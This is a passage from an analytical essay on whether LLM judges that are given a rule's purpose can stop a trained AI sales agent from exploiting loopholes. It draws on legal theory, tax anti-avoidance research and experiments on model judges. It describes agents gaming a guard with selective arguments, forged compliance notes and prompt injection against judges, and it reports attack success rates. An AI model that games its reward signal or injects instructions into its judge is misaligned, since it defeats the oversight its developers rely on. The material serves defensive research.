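The same act can be a loophole or not, depending on which purpose the judge picks. The ban on vehicles in the park might serve quiet, safety or clean air. A fast electric scooter threatens safety but makes little noise and no fumes, while a truck parked with its engine running is noisy and dirty but unlikely to hit anyone. A man who carries a loud stereo into the park on foot has found a loophole if the rule is there for quiet, but not if it is there for safety. Janeček and Sartor's chatbot added another possible purpose, protecting the grass, which would matter most for heavy vehicles.

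Courts often have to reconstruct a law's purpose from old records, which may not settle the question. In 1892 the US Supreme Court held that a church that brought in a pastor from abroad had not broken a law against paying the passage of foreign labourers. Schauer notes that more than a century later two legal scholars, Adrian Vermeule and Carol Chomsky, still disagreed about whether the legislative history supported the Court. A company can avoid this difficulty by stating a rule's purpose when it writes the rule.

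When a rule has several purposes, someone still has to decide what the judge should do. In a hypothetical example, a rule has three purposes. A disguised sales message has an 80% chance of appearing to violate each one, while an honest notice has a 10% chance, and all the chances are independent.

| When the judge blocks a message | Disguised sales messages that pass | Honest notices that it blocks |
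|---|---|---|
| It seems to violate any one purpose | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| It seems to violate at least two | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| It seems to violate all three | 48.8% | 0.1% |

If the judge may choose a different purpose for each case, an agent can look for messages that lead the judge to choose the purpose most favourable to the agent. Fixing the policy in advance prevents this, but it means accepting one row of the table for every case.

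A rule's purpose can also be described at several levels of generality. The company bans promotional messages to spare customers pressure. It spares them pressure to keep their trust, and it values their trust because trusted companies make money. Judged by that last purpose, the storage message might look like a success. *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case from 1889 that Schauer discusses, raises the same problem in law. Elmer Palmer killed his grandfather, whose will left him property. The majority and the dissent agreed that the statute on wills, read literally, gave Palmer the property. On a narrow view, the statute's purpose was to carry out the grandfather's written wishes, which supported the same result. The broader principle that nobody should profit from a murder supported the opposite result, and the majority refused to let Palmer inherit.

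Schauer thinks Hart's later concession to purpose covered only the particular rule's purpose. Hart would probably have objected to a judge who set aside both a rule's language and its purpose for the sake of justice or good policy in general, whereas Fuller might have been more sympathetic. The narrower approach is safer for a guard, because a judge told to apply only the rule's purpose, such as "sparing customers pressure", has less room to accept a profitable excuse.

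### Giving the agent something to argue with

A judge with discretion has to consider reasons, and the agent can supply them. Janeček and Sartor illustrate this by modelling legal interpretation as a set of arguments that attack one another. In their example, a park bans vehicles, and an officer argues that "vehicle" ordinarily includes bicycles, so a boy called Tom must leave his outside. Tom's side replies that excluding children's bicycles from the ban helps families to enjoy the park and does no significant harm to anyone's peace or safety. In the model, an argument can attack only an argument that is no stronger than itself. Janeček and Sartor rank Tom's purposive argument above the officer's, so Tom may take his bicycle into the park.

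The sales agent can copy Tom's method. It might write that customers who lose a week of files suffer far more than customers who feel a little pressure, so an early warning with a deadline serves the rule's purpose. If the judge accepts the claim about lost files, the conclusion follows. This is an objection to premise 3, because a judge may fully understand the purpose and still reach the wrong verdict from false or selective facts. Gregory's mistake, from a planner's point of view, was to give the new company no business at all. A more careful adviser would have given it some business and recorded a reason for its existence in meeting minutes.

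The company can respond by controlling what counts as evidence. It can let the judge consult the account records, which would show that nothing happens on Friday, and instruct it to disregard the agent's own explanations. It can also make doubtful cases count against the agent. Tax research offers some support for this. Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, found that such rules affected avoidance most among firms in countries where the taxpayer carries the burden of proof, and among firms that had previously avoided the most tax. These measures limit the agent's arguments but don't remove them, because the agent still writes the message and so chooses which true facts the judge sees first.

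### Fair notice and who gets to decide

Even if a judge always identified the purpose correctly, premise 4 would still be open to dispute, because it lets the judge condemn conduct that the text permits. Schauer argues that people sometimes have to live with a bad result from a rule's wording, because the alternative is to let judges, bureaucrats or police officers change the wording whenever they think, perhaps mistakenly, that they can improve on it. His earlier book, *Playing by the Rules* (1991), defends rules as devices for allocating power among decision-makers. On this view, a strict reading can be justified even when a purposive one would give a better answer in a particular case, because the question is who should have the authority to decide.

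Fair notice matters most when the purposive reading is the stricter one. Schauer cites the jurist Samuel Pufendorf's example of a surgeon who performs an emergency operation in a street where the law forbids drawing blood. Excusing the surgeon surprises nobody. But the man with the blanket in Fuller's railway station could read the ban on sleeping, stay awake, and still be fined for violating its purpose. Closing a loophole always means penalizing people who, like him, followed the rule as written, so the benefit claimed in premise 4 and the loss of notice come from the same cases.

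Tax law illustrates the problem. Since *Gregory*, American courts have used the "economic substance" doctrine to deny tax benefits to transactions that lack such substance, as Robertson, Quinn and Carr (2010) explain in *Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine*. The courts came to disagree about how to test for substance, so the outcome could depend on which court heard the case. A 2010 statute resolved the split, according to Baker Donelson's *Congress Clarifies The Economic Substance Doctrine* (2010). The statute also attached a strict-liability penalty, according to the National Law Review, so good faith is no defence for a taxpayer who misjudges the test. Poland enacted a general anti-avoidance rule in 2003, but its Constitutional Tribunal struck the rule down in May 2004, as Cowx and Kerr (2020) recount in *The general anti-avoidance rule*, an earlier draft of their study.

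This objection is much weaker for a company's own software. An AI sales agent has no settled plans that a surprise verdict would upset, and the company can choose to give up predictability in exchange for fewer loopholes. But staff still need to know which messages will go out, and an outside developer who builds a product on the agent needs to know what the guard will allow. Schauer's point about power also applies, because a company that leaves the scope of its rule to a language model gives some control over the rule to whoever trained that model. And if the guard blocks honest messages unpredictably, the agent may learn to avoid a whole subject that customers need to hear about, such as expiring cards.

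### Rules, standards and rare cases

In law, a rule is a precise instruction, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and a standard is an evaluative one, such as a ban on unreasonable speed. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow distinguished them by when they get their content. Lawmakers define a rule before people act, while a court defines much of a standard afterwards. A rule costs more to write but less for people and courts to apply. If writing the rule costs an extra F and each application saves s, the rule becomes cheaper overall after F/s cases. Precise rules therefore suit common, repetitive conduct, and standards suit rare or varied conduct.

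In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), the tax scholar David Weisbach argues that a transaction does not stay rare if a rule taxes it too lightly, because taxpayers discover it and switch to it. Someone who writes precise tax rules therefore cannot ignore odd cases, and each patch makes the law longer and creates new boundaries to exploit. A standard against abuse lets the ordinary rules stay simple, since a court can deal with the odd transaction when it turns up. Rare cases can also become common in a training run. In the first section's calculation, the sales messages that the guard missed grew from 0.1% to 77% of the agent's output.

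Weisbach's reasoning is the best legal support for premise 4, because it gives a reason to let a court condemn odd transactions that the detailed rules permit. It also suggests dividing the work, so that labels or a definition handle the blunt sales messages that arrive every day and the purposive judge handles messages unlike any of them. Someone still has to notice which messages are unusual, and an agent has a strong incentive to make an unusual message look ordinary.

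### Do purposive anti-avoidance rules reduce avoidance?

The available studies suggest that general anti-avoidance rules reduce tax avoidance. Cowx and Kerr compared firms before and after a country enacted or strengthened such a rule, using firms elsewhere as the comparison and pooling the results across countries. Avoidance fell by an amount they describe as statistically and economically significant. It fell for both domestic and multinational firms, whether the country was adopting its first rule or strengthening an existing one.

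Two other results reported in their 2020 draft bear on the objections. The effect was larger in countries where enforcement had seemed weak. Firms' effective tax rates, roughly the share of their reported profits that goes in tax, also became less volatile, although a vague rule might be expected to make tax bills harder to predict. But a steadier tax rate is only an indirect sign of predictability, because firms may have paid steadier amounts by keeping well away from a boundary they couldn't locate.

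Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, followed 517 Chinese firms from 2006 to 2010 and found less tax avoidance after a general anti-avoidance rule took effect on 1 January 2008. China cut its standard corporate tax rate from 33% to 25% on the same day, which makes the rule's effect harder to isolate. Koch, Rehrl and Spengel (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, a review of the European Union's measures, say that studies of such rules generally find significant reductions. Their examples are these same two studies, so the review adds little independent evidence.

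However, Cowx and Kerr's draft describes a 2017 OECD study whose results were weaker when its measure of anti-avoidance rules included general rules and rules on foreign subsidiaries. The OECD researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. The draft also gives reasons why a general rule might fail or backfire. Tax authorities and firms often settle by bargaining, so a firm may take additional aggressive positions to have something to concede. In a 2013 poll by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, 30% of participants did not consider general rules when managing tax risk.

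Measurement is a general weakness of this literature. A low tax rate may reflect either a loophole or a deduction that lawmakers wanted firms to take. Koch and colleagues report that correcting for double-counted profits lowered one well-known estimate of the annual US revenue loss from profit shifting from $77–111 billion to about $11 billion. Countries also enforce similar laws differently, and the OECD's *Anti avoidance rules against international tax planning* ranks countries by the strength of their rules without accounting for enforcement.

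More importantly for AI, tax avoidance can fall without anyone getting better at recognising loopholes. Firms may avoid doubtful schemes for fear of a penalty, a long dispute or bad publicity. An agent in training loses little when the guard blocks a message, and it can try again at once, whereas a tax adviser usually can't submit a hundred variants of a scheme to the same court and get a score for each. The tax evidence therefore supports using purposive rules against people who would be harmed by losing, but gives much weaker support for using them as a training signal.

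### A closed rule and an open judge

A purposive judge is also a learned model, so it can have the right purpose in its instructions and still overlook a false deadline. This is the most fundamental objection to premise 3, and rewording the rule doesn't answer it. The reply can only be that a model that has read a great deal about how people sell things may recognise a new form of false deadline better than a classifier trained on 20,000 labelled messages. Whether models do this consistently is an empirical question, and their interpretations can change with how the question is worded.

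The argument doesn't cover forged clearances. If an agent adds a false note from the compliance department to "Upgrade today and save 20%", the message still violates the text of the company's rule as well as its purpose, so it isn't a loophole under premise 1. Concluding that an agent cannot game a purposive judge would require the further, false premise that every way past the judge is a loophole.

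If the argument is sound, a judge that is given a rule's purpose should miss fewer messages that follow the rule's wording but defeat its purpose. Its advantage over a classifier should be largest on messages least like the labelled ones. The judge should do no better against forged clearances, flattering style or odd strings of characters, and it may do worse if it is more likely than a classifier to follow instructions in the material it judges.

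The effect on training depends on whether the agent first finds a loophole or a flaw in the guard. Suppose a classifier passes 2% of violating messages because of loopholes and 0.1% because of its own flaws, while a purposive judge passes 0.1% because of loopholes and 0.5% because the message fools it. If attempts are independent, the agent needs about 96 tries for an 87% chance of getting past the classifier and about 340 for the same chance against the judge. The judge is better on these invented figures, but the agent still gets through, and five out of six of its successes come from fooling the judge.

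## Do language models weigh a rule's purpose when they judge?

Language models do consider a rule's purpose when they judge, but in most tests so far the rule's wording has affected their verdicts more. A judge influenced more by wording may well pass the storage message, which stays within the company's definition of "promotional" but defeats the definition's purpose.

### How people judge

Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida sorted cases into the four groups described in the first section and asked people whether somebody had broken a rule. The rule's text and purpose both affected people's answers, but text mattered more. People gave more weight to a rule's moral purpose when conditions encouraged spontaneous judgment, and kept closer to the text when conditions encouraged analysis.

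In 2023 Brian Flanagan and colleagues tested how time limits affect people's judgments of whether someone has broken a rule. Some participants had to answer within four seconds, and others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) reports the results. Under time pressure, a violation of the rule's text increased the share of people who said the rule had been broken by about 48 percentage points, and a violation of its purpose increased it by about 39. After the delay, the increases were about 66 points for text and 24 for purpose. One explanation is that the delay lets people suppress an immediate moral reaction.

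These results give Fuller some support, since he thought people grasp a rule's purpose too quickly to notice. But wording had the larger effect even at four seconds. A language model that copied people perfectly would also favour wording over purpose, so closely matching human judgment doesn't make a model a good guard against loopholes.

### Stories written after the models' training

A model could match people's judgments because the published experiments were in its training data. Nunes and colleagues tested this by writing new versions of four old stories. In one, a restaurant forbids dogs so that noisy pets won't disturb its customers. A well-behaved service dog violates only the rule's text, and a squawking parrot violates only its purpose. They gave the old or new stories to 115 people and to four models that were trained before the new stories were written: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus,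 Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2, all released in 2024 or shortly before.

Text and purpose both affected every model's ratings on both the old and new stories, so memory of published answers can't be the whole explanation. On the old stories, violating a rule's text raised the models' ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points on a seven-point scale, while violating its purpose raised them by 1.7 to 2.6. On the new stories the two effects were nearly equal, at 2.6 to 3.5 points for text and 2.4 to 3.2 for purpose. People also gave slightly less weight to text in the new stories. The researchers had tried to match the two sets of stories and had predicted no difference, and they could not say what caused it. How much weight a model appears to give a rule's text therefore depends partly on details of the stories that their writers didn't notice.

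A second experiment used newer and mostly smaller models (Qwen 3, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash). The new stories were online by then, so this experiment could no longer test for memory. It tested whether the results would hold when the instructions varied and the answer scale was reversed, and they did. Across these variations, the effect of text stayed between about 1.75 and 2.72, and the effect of purpose between about 0.8 and 1.19.

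The models' average ratings also correlated closely with people's. The median correlation was about 0.91 and the lowest was 0.78. That sounds reassuring, but a high correlation can hide a serious weakness on loopholes, as these invented ratings show:

| Group | People's average rating | Model's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 6.5 | 7 |
| Text only | 4.5 | 6 |
| Purpose only | 3.5 | 2 |
| Off-topic | 1.5 | 1 |

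A rating of 7 means "certainly broke the rule". The two columns have a correlation of 0.92, but people are undecided about whether the loophole breaks the rule, while the model confidently judges that it doesn't.

The models' answers also varied less than people's, although the researchers had tuned the models' randomness to imitate human variety. In the first experiment, the average standard deviation was 1.16 for people and about 0.6 for Claude 3 and GPT-4o. Consistent verdicts are useful in a guard, but an agent that gets a message past the judge once can expect the same message to pass again.

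### The loophole case

The clearest evidence on loopholes comes from a third experiment, in which the 2024 models had to say yes or no to whether someone had broken the rule. Some prompts included a reminder that the model had only four seconds to answer, and others told it to reflect for 15 seconds. For two of the models, Nunes and colleagues report how often they found a violation when an act broke only the text or only the purpose:

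| Model | Reminder in the prompt | Text only | Purpose only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Four seconds | 89% | 18% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Reflect for 15 seconds | 98% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Four seconds | 54% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Reflect for 15 seconds | 70% | 49% |

Claude 3 would usually turn away the service dog and admit the parrot, the opposite of what a guard serving the restaurant's purpose should do. Gemini was almost evenly divided on the parrot. Both models are more than two years old, and their developers have replaced them several times.

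Each answer was a single number, so the reminders could not give a model more or less time. Any change in the verdict came from reading the reminder. Though irrelevant to the case, the reminders affected the four newer models in a follow-up experiment, but not GPT-4o or Llama. When told to reflect, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, like people, gave text more weight and purpose less, whereas GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave purpose more weight. These effects were less stable than those of text and purpose, and many disappeared when the researchers changed the instructions.

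Claude Sonnet 5, one of the most recent models in the study, answered the same kind of yes-or-no question at three levels of reasoning effort. The effect of text on its verdicts was 0.79 at low effort, 0.76 at medium and 0.69 at high. This effect is the average rate of "violation" verdicts in the two groups of acts that break the text, minus the average rate in the two groups that don't. An effect of 0.79 implies that Sonnet 5 condemned at most about 42% of the loopholes, and it would reach that ceiling only if it condemned every act that broke the text and no off-topic acts. At high effort the ceiling is about 62%. Both ceilings are approximate because the effects come from a fitted statistical model. The true rates could be much lower.

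### Does more reasoning bring in the purpose?

Nunes and colleagues call the falling effect of text in Sonnet 5 a purposivist trend, and they also report one for GPT-oss, an open model. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no detectable change with effort. Each model gave 60 sets of answers at each effort level, so the experiment could have missed small effects.

A smaller effect of text doesn't necessarily mean that a model catches more loopholes. Sonnet 5 may have counted more parrots as violations, or it may have counted fewer service dogs. Across all five models, more effort made "violation" verdicts slightly less common, and GPT-oss found more violations at low effort than at medium or high. The trend may therefore be mostly leniency towards acts that break only the text. This kind of purposive reading would allow Fuller's memorial truck but wouldn't stop the storage message.

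The researchers also read a small sample of the models' written reasoning. It tended to be textualist even when the act violated only the rule's purpose, and few of the traces acknowledged that purpose. So a reasoning judge won't necessarily reason about purpose, even when it is given the purpose. These experiments don't test whether a judge's reasoning helps when another model trains against that judge.

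The experiments measured what models do by default. Each model had to judge whether someone "broke the rule", and in ordinary English a man who brings a parrot into a restaurant that forbids dogs arguably hasn't. A company can instead instruct its judge to count any message that defeats the rule's purpose as a violation. A model that finds no violation in the parrot case by default might find one under that instruction.

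### Changing the stated purpose

If a model uses the purpose it is given, its verdicts should change when the purpose does. *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (Engel and McAdams, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo on Hart's rule banning vehicles from a park. The model was given one of six reasons for the ban: noise and fumes, accidents, lack of space, damage to the grass and gardens, crowding by visitors from outside the area, or loss of beauty. For each reason, it was asked about each of 25 objects, from cars to crutches, 100 times.

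The ban's purpose made little difference to the model's ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating for an automobile was 78 when the ban was meant to prevent accidents and 82 when it was meant to save space. Ratings for pogo sticks varied more, from 36 when the problem was noise and fumes to 50 when it was accidents. No difference between two purposes for the same object was statistically significant at the 5% level. Engel and McAdams point out that this test means little here, because asking the model more times can make even a tiny difference significant. The size of the differences matters more, and they were small. Engel and McAdams concluded that the model showed little tendency to extend the ban to objects that cause the harm it was meant to prevent, or to exempt objects that don't.

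Some of the changes also made little sense. For example, cars got a lower rating under a ban meant to prevent collisions than under one meant to save space, though the first ban should cover them at least as clearly.

The experiment is limited evidence about judges, partly because GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models. The prompt also asked the model to estimate how many people in a survey would say that the object fell under the rule, rather than to decide the case itself. A model could understand the rule's purpose and still predict, perhaps correctly, that most people would ignore it. In Janeček and Sartor's conversation with a much newer ChatGPT, the answer about bicycles did depend on the purpose, but that was only one conversation. Alloula and colleagues' finding that safety judges seldom changed their verdicts to fit a new definition of "safe" is more recent than the GPT-3.5 result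 and supports the same conclusion.

### Telling the judge how to interpret

A designer can tell the judge which method of interpretation to use instead of stating a purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) presents 12 such instructions. One, called "Narrow", resembles textualism, and another, "Broad", resembles purposivism. The other ten come from more specific maxims that lawyers use to read statutes. The researchers adapted 56 rules from an early version of the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They asked five open models whether chatbot answers in WildChat, a collection of real conversations, complied with the rules.

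The models often disagreed when they were given no instructions about interpretation. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of these rules, one about recognising equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, the figure was above 85%.

The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If p is the share of judges that give a particular verdict, entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible verdicts. With five judges and a yes-or-no question, it is 0 when they all agree, about 0.72 when one dissents and about 0.97 when they split three to two. He and colleagues took the five rules with the most disagreement and tried all 12 instructions on 5,000 conversations. For each rule, entropy was highest or nearly highest with no instruction, so most instructions brought the models closer together. Many instructions reduced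 disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

The instructions also changed verdicts within a single model, and "Broad" and "Narrow" changed many of them. A designer can therefore influence how a judge reads a rule, but this doesn't explain all the disagreement between models. Qwen 2.5's verdicts on the equality rule hardly changed between instructions (entropy of at most 0.03), even though it is one of the two rules on which different models disagreed most. Perhaps most of the conversations had nothing to do with equality, and some models counted that as compliance while others counted it as failure. An instruction to read broadly or narrowly wouldn't necessarily resolve that difference.

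One result seems to contradict the finding that models favour a rule's text. He et al. took the conversations in which the "Broad" and "Narrow" instructions led a model to opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict the model gave without either instruction. On average, all five models agreed with their "Broad" verdict more often than with their "Narrow" one.

The likely explanation is that the rules differ. "No dogs" has a fairly definite meaning, and the restaurant's reason for it can conflict with that meaning. A rule such as "minimize existential risks for humanity" has little definite meaning, and He and colleagues did not state its purpose separately. Reading such a rule broadly means stretching vague words as far as they will go, which is different from following a purpose against clear words. A model could easily follow a rule's words where they are clear and stretch them where they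 are vague. The sales company's judge might then read "harmful" broadly but still allow the storage message under a ban on naming "a price, a discount or an offer".

Reading a rule broadly can also go badly wrong. In a conversation that He and colleagues describe, GPT-4 played a robot that operates a lift and obeys Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When a passenger said a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, the robot shut a couple in the lift to protect them. It later let them out on the grounds that keeping them there would do more harm than good.

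### Rewriting the rule

A designer can also make the rule clearer instead of changing the judge. He and colleagues had a small language model propose new wordings for five rules and kept those that reduced disagreement among the 12 ways of reading. They used both repeated prompting and reinforcement learning, with a penalty for large edits. Seven people checked whether the new wordings had changed the rules' meaning.

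Among the revisions that most of the checkers accepted, the best cut the average entropy from between 0.27 and 0.41 to between 0.02 and 0.10 on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting. One changed a duty to "minimize overall threats to humanity" to a duty to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and the entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. With 12 readings, one dissenter gives an entropy of about 0.41, so this drop is like going from one dissenter in every conversation to one in about every 12 conversations.

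Readings of a rule can agree, however, without serving its purpose. One of the original rules required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. The revised rule requires only that answers not "promote or condone" them, and the entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. An answer that describes torture without comment arguably breaks the original rule but satisfies the revised one, so the readings may agree more because the new rule requires less. He and colleagues acknowledge that revisions can shift a rule's meaning and that their method doesn't guarantee what the rule-maker intended. All 12 readings also came from one model, so a blind spot in that model could produce perfect agreement on a reading that leaves a loophole.

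### One rule among 57

The experiments so far gave a model one rule at a time, but AI developers often write dozens. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested what happens when a judge is given all the rules at once. They used a simplified list of the 57 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Six recent judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, assessed 500 chatbot answers in two ways, with a separate call for each rule and with all the rules in a single call.

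Depending on the judge, 37 to 45 of the 57 rules (64.9% to 78.9%) showed a statistically significant change. Almost all the changes were towards leniency, meaning that the judge found fewer violations of a rule when that rule was shown with the others. Many of the largest changes concerned style, such as being concise or warm, but all six judges also became more lenient about a rule that forbids a model from pursuing objectives nobody gave it. Liao and colleagues list "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions" among the important rules that judges applied more leniently, so judges may apply even an instruction about purpose less strictly when it is one item in a long list.

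In one example, a tired parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old and wants a plain yes or no. The chatbot gives a dose and says it would probably try the drug for a few weeks. Given only the rule against regulated advice, Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation because the answer recommended a particular treatment for a particular child. Given all 57 rules, it identified the same problem but called it minor and found no violation.

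The researchers also measured how often the verdict on the whole list conflicted with the verdicts on the individual rules, counting a violation of any one rule as a violation of the list. The conflict rate rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57.

Part of that rise may be false alarms adding up. Suppose a judge that sees one rule at a time wrongly reports a violation 3% of the time, and these errors are independent. Over 57 separate calls, it would report at least one violation in about 82% of answers that break no rules. If it then correctly passed those answers when shown the whole list, its verdicts would count as inconsistent. False alarms can't explain everything, since a judge's verdicts on individual rules also changed. But the study has no agreed set of right answers, so it can't show which verdict was better.

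Some of the leniency may be good interpretation. Lawyers read a statute as a whole, and Fuller thought its structure helps determine what its parts mean. If "Be concise" appears next to a rule about being thorough, that is a reason to be lenient toward a long answer. Such a reason is harder to find in the melatonin case, where no other rule on the list obviously permits medical advice for a child.

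The attempted remedies had mixed results:

- **Checking every rule.** Forcing the judge to give a verdict on each rule before its overall verdict reduced conflicts for three judges and increased them for two.
- **Ranking the rules.** Adding OpenAI's own order of priority also helped three judges and made two worse. Even when the researchers counted only missed violations of the highest-ranked rules and overall verdicts that no separate verdict supported, every judge was inconsistent in at least 20% of cases.
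- **Training the judge.** Reinforcement learning cut the conflict rate of one judge, Gemma 4, from 70.9% to 37.5% on new cases. Its verdicts on the whole list moved towards its earlier verdicts on single rules.
- **Revising the list.** Gemma 4 also rewrote the rules itself, adding explicit priorities and exemptions, and then judged cases under the new versions. The two best versions resolved 17.8% and 21.4% of the cases, and about 4% became inconsistent.

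Liao and colleagues note that they could equally have trained Gemma in the other direction, making its verdicts on single rules as lenient as its verdicts on the list. Either choice would make the verdicts consistent. A company worried about missed loopholes has some reason to prefer the stricter single-rule verdicts, but it would pay for more calls and probably block more honest messages.

### Can anyone rely on these interpretations?

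Lawyers have argued about this question since judges began to consult chatbots. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, suggested that language models could help courts find the ordinary meaning of words. Engel and McAdams made a similar case that year, on the grounds that a model has learned from more writing than any person could read and that their experiments cost only about $50. They did not want courts to rely on a model alone, and they warned that the wrong method produces junk science. Their own tests showed how easily that happens. Of four reasonable ways of asking whether an object is a vehicle, two made the model include too much, one made it include too little, and only the fourth came fairly close to a survey of more than 2,800 people.

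The legal scholars James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein take the opposite view in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025). They argue that language models are not yet fit for use by judges because the results that supporters have published are brittle and often arbitrary. They also question whether the method measures what it is meant to measure, since neither a huge body of training text nor a persuasive answer shows that the answer is a legitimate interpretation of the law.

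The later experiments partly answer the first objection. Nunes and colleagues found that a rule's text and purpose both affected judgments under every instruction and answer scale they tried, and they suggest that models may no longer lack the human ability to notice unexpected features that matter to a case. But a model that reliably notices purpose can still be unreliable about whether purpose decides the case. The weight of purpose varied from one set of stories to another, and for most of the rules Liao and colleagues studied, a rule's surroundings changed how often judges found it broken.

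The second objection is weaker for a company's guard than for a court. A court needs a reading that the public can accept as law, whereas the sales company can decide that the storage message breaks its rule and then test whether the judge gives the same verdict. The test is informative only if it includes many messages that violate the rule's purpose but not its wording, and if the judge is given the same instructions and list of rules that it will have in use. A judge that scores well on blunt sales messages, or that matches public opinion on average, could still let through most messages that exploit loopholes.

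## Can a submission give its judge instructions?

A message can contain text addressed to the judge, and the judge may obey it. The experiments in the previous section tested how models weigh a rule's text against its purpose when nobody is trying to mislead them. That skill is of little use if "Upgrade today and save 20%" is followed by a line telling the judge which verdict to give, and the judge obeys. How often this works depends heavily on the judge. In one 2026 test, a false note reversed fewer than 1% of the strongest model's correct verdicts and more than 75% of a small model's.

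### One stream of text

A program gets a verdict from a language model by filling in a template with the rule, the message and a request for a decision, then sending the result as a single sequence of tokens. The model bases its answer on the whole sequence, so a heading or quotation marks around the message are just more text. Chat models use special markers to separate the developer's words from the user's, and are trained to give the developer's words priority. But they learn this priority only from examples and may not apply it to unusual input. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, notes that injected text becomes more effective when it imitates the special markers.

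A label-trained classifier does not follow instructions in a submission. If the sales agent adds a line claiming that the compliance department has cleared its message, the classifier scores the line as more text. The line can still change the verdict, depending on the labelled messages used to train the classifier. WildGuard missed all 50 harmful answers when Eiras and colleagues surrounded them with refusals that contained no instructions.

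Attacking a language model takes less work than attacking a classifier. An agent can tell the language model what it wants in plain English, whereas it usually has to search for wording that happens to lower a classifier's score. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a simple command fooled each of the five tested models more often than an elaborate technique did.

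### Twelve judges and fifteen attacks

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, compared 12 judges on eight tasks, including translation, programming and mathematics. The judges included general models given a prompt, such as Llama 3.1, and models fine-tuned for judging, such as JudgeLM and PandaLM.

Across seven attacks, the average success rate was 69.0% against JudgeLM-13B, 71.3% against GPT-4o and 75.2% against DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a model for judging, as was done with JudgeLM-13B, gives the strongest protection. The difference of about two points between JudgeLM-13B and GPT-4o is weak evidence for that, because each task had only 20 to 30 examples. The attacks also inflated DeepSeek-R1's scores far more than GPT-4o's, with an average undeserved gain of 0.56 compared with 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

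In these success rates, an attack counts as successful if the judge's score changes more favourably than an automatic measure of the answer's quality. For example, an attack that lowers the measured quality by 0.3 and the judge's score by 0.2 is a success, even though the judge marked the answer down. The rates therefore don't mean that 70% of bad answers would get past a guard.

Attacks worked less often when the judge compared two answers instead of scoring one. The strongest attack on OpenChat 3.5, a small open model, succeeded every time against single scores but only 28% of the time in comparisons. Some of that gap comes from how success is defined, because a small undeserved gain counts as a success in single scoring but may not change the judge's choice in a comparison. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, also found that judges are easier to manipulate when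 they give absolute scores. A guard normally sees one message at a time, which is the more vulnerable setup.

The wording of the judge's prompt mattered too. Li and colleagues tested three attacks on translation with several standard templates. Against Llama 3.1, the average success rate was about 1% with a template that told the judge to write its own answer first, and 43% with one from Google. But with the template that protected Llama, 62% of attacks succeeded against Mistral, another small model. The researchers then used an automatic search to find a better template, which cut the success rate against Mistral to 17.5%. They write that the new template also beat the existing ones on OpenChat, but in their table it did worse than two of the three. A company therefore can't assume that a template tested on one model will protect another.

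### Newer models and their classifier-like rivals

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested current language models alongside 14 "decision models", which answer a question about a text with a probability, without generating any writing. Decision models resemble label-trained classifiers, but they can receive a rule as part of the question. Each test item had a better and a worse answer. In 300 pairs, Subramanian added a note to the worse answer, falsely telling the judge that someone had verified that answer, and counted how many previously correct verdicts changed. All the judges had instructions to ignore claims about grading.

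| Judge | Type | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | Language model | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | Language model | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | Language model | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Small language model | 77.3% |
| DReX-Max | Decision model | 0.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | Decision model | 23.3% |
| Kev-4B | Decision model | 32.2% |
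| Mercury-Decide | Decision model | 49.0% |

A classifier built on a language model can therefore keep much of the weakness. It may have learned what "verified" means in its original training, and it was never trained with labels to distrust the word. Kev-4B comes from the same base model as Qwen3.5-4B and was fooled less than half as often, so training a model to give verdicts may help, though the two models' training also differed in other ways. Larger Kev models weren't better protected when choosing between two answers. The note reversed 23% of verdicts for the smallest version and 36% for the largest.

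The low figures for the large language models are encouraging, but they may not show that these models ignored the note. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the note was present. A judge that ignored the note would have stayed at 74.6%, so Haiku seems to have counted it against the answer. That helped in this test because the note was always on the worse answer. In the sales company, a judge that does the same could block an honest notice that mentions a genuine compliance check.

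The note's wording was also fixed, but an agent in training can keep changing what it writes. With repeated attempts, it can get past even a judge that fails only 2.3% of the time. Subramanian recommends measuring a decision model's resistance to injection before using it on text from an optimised system.

### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

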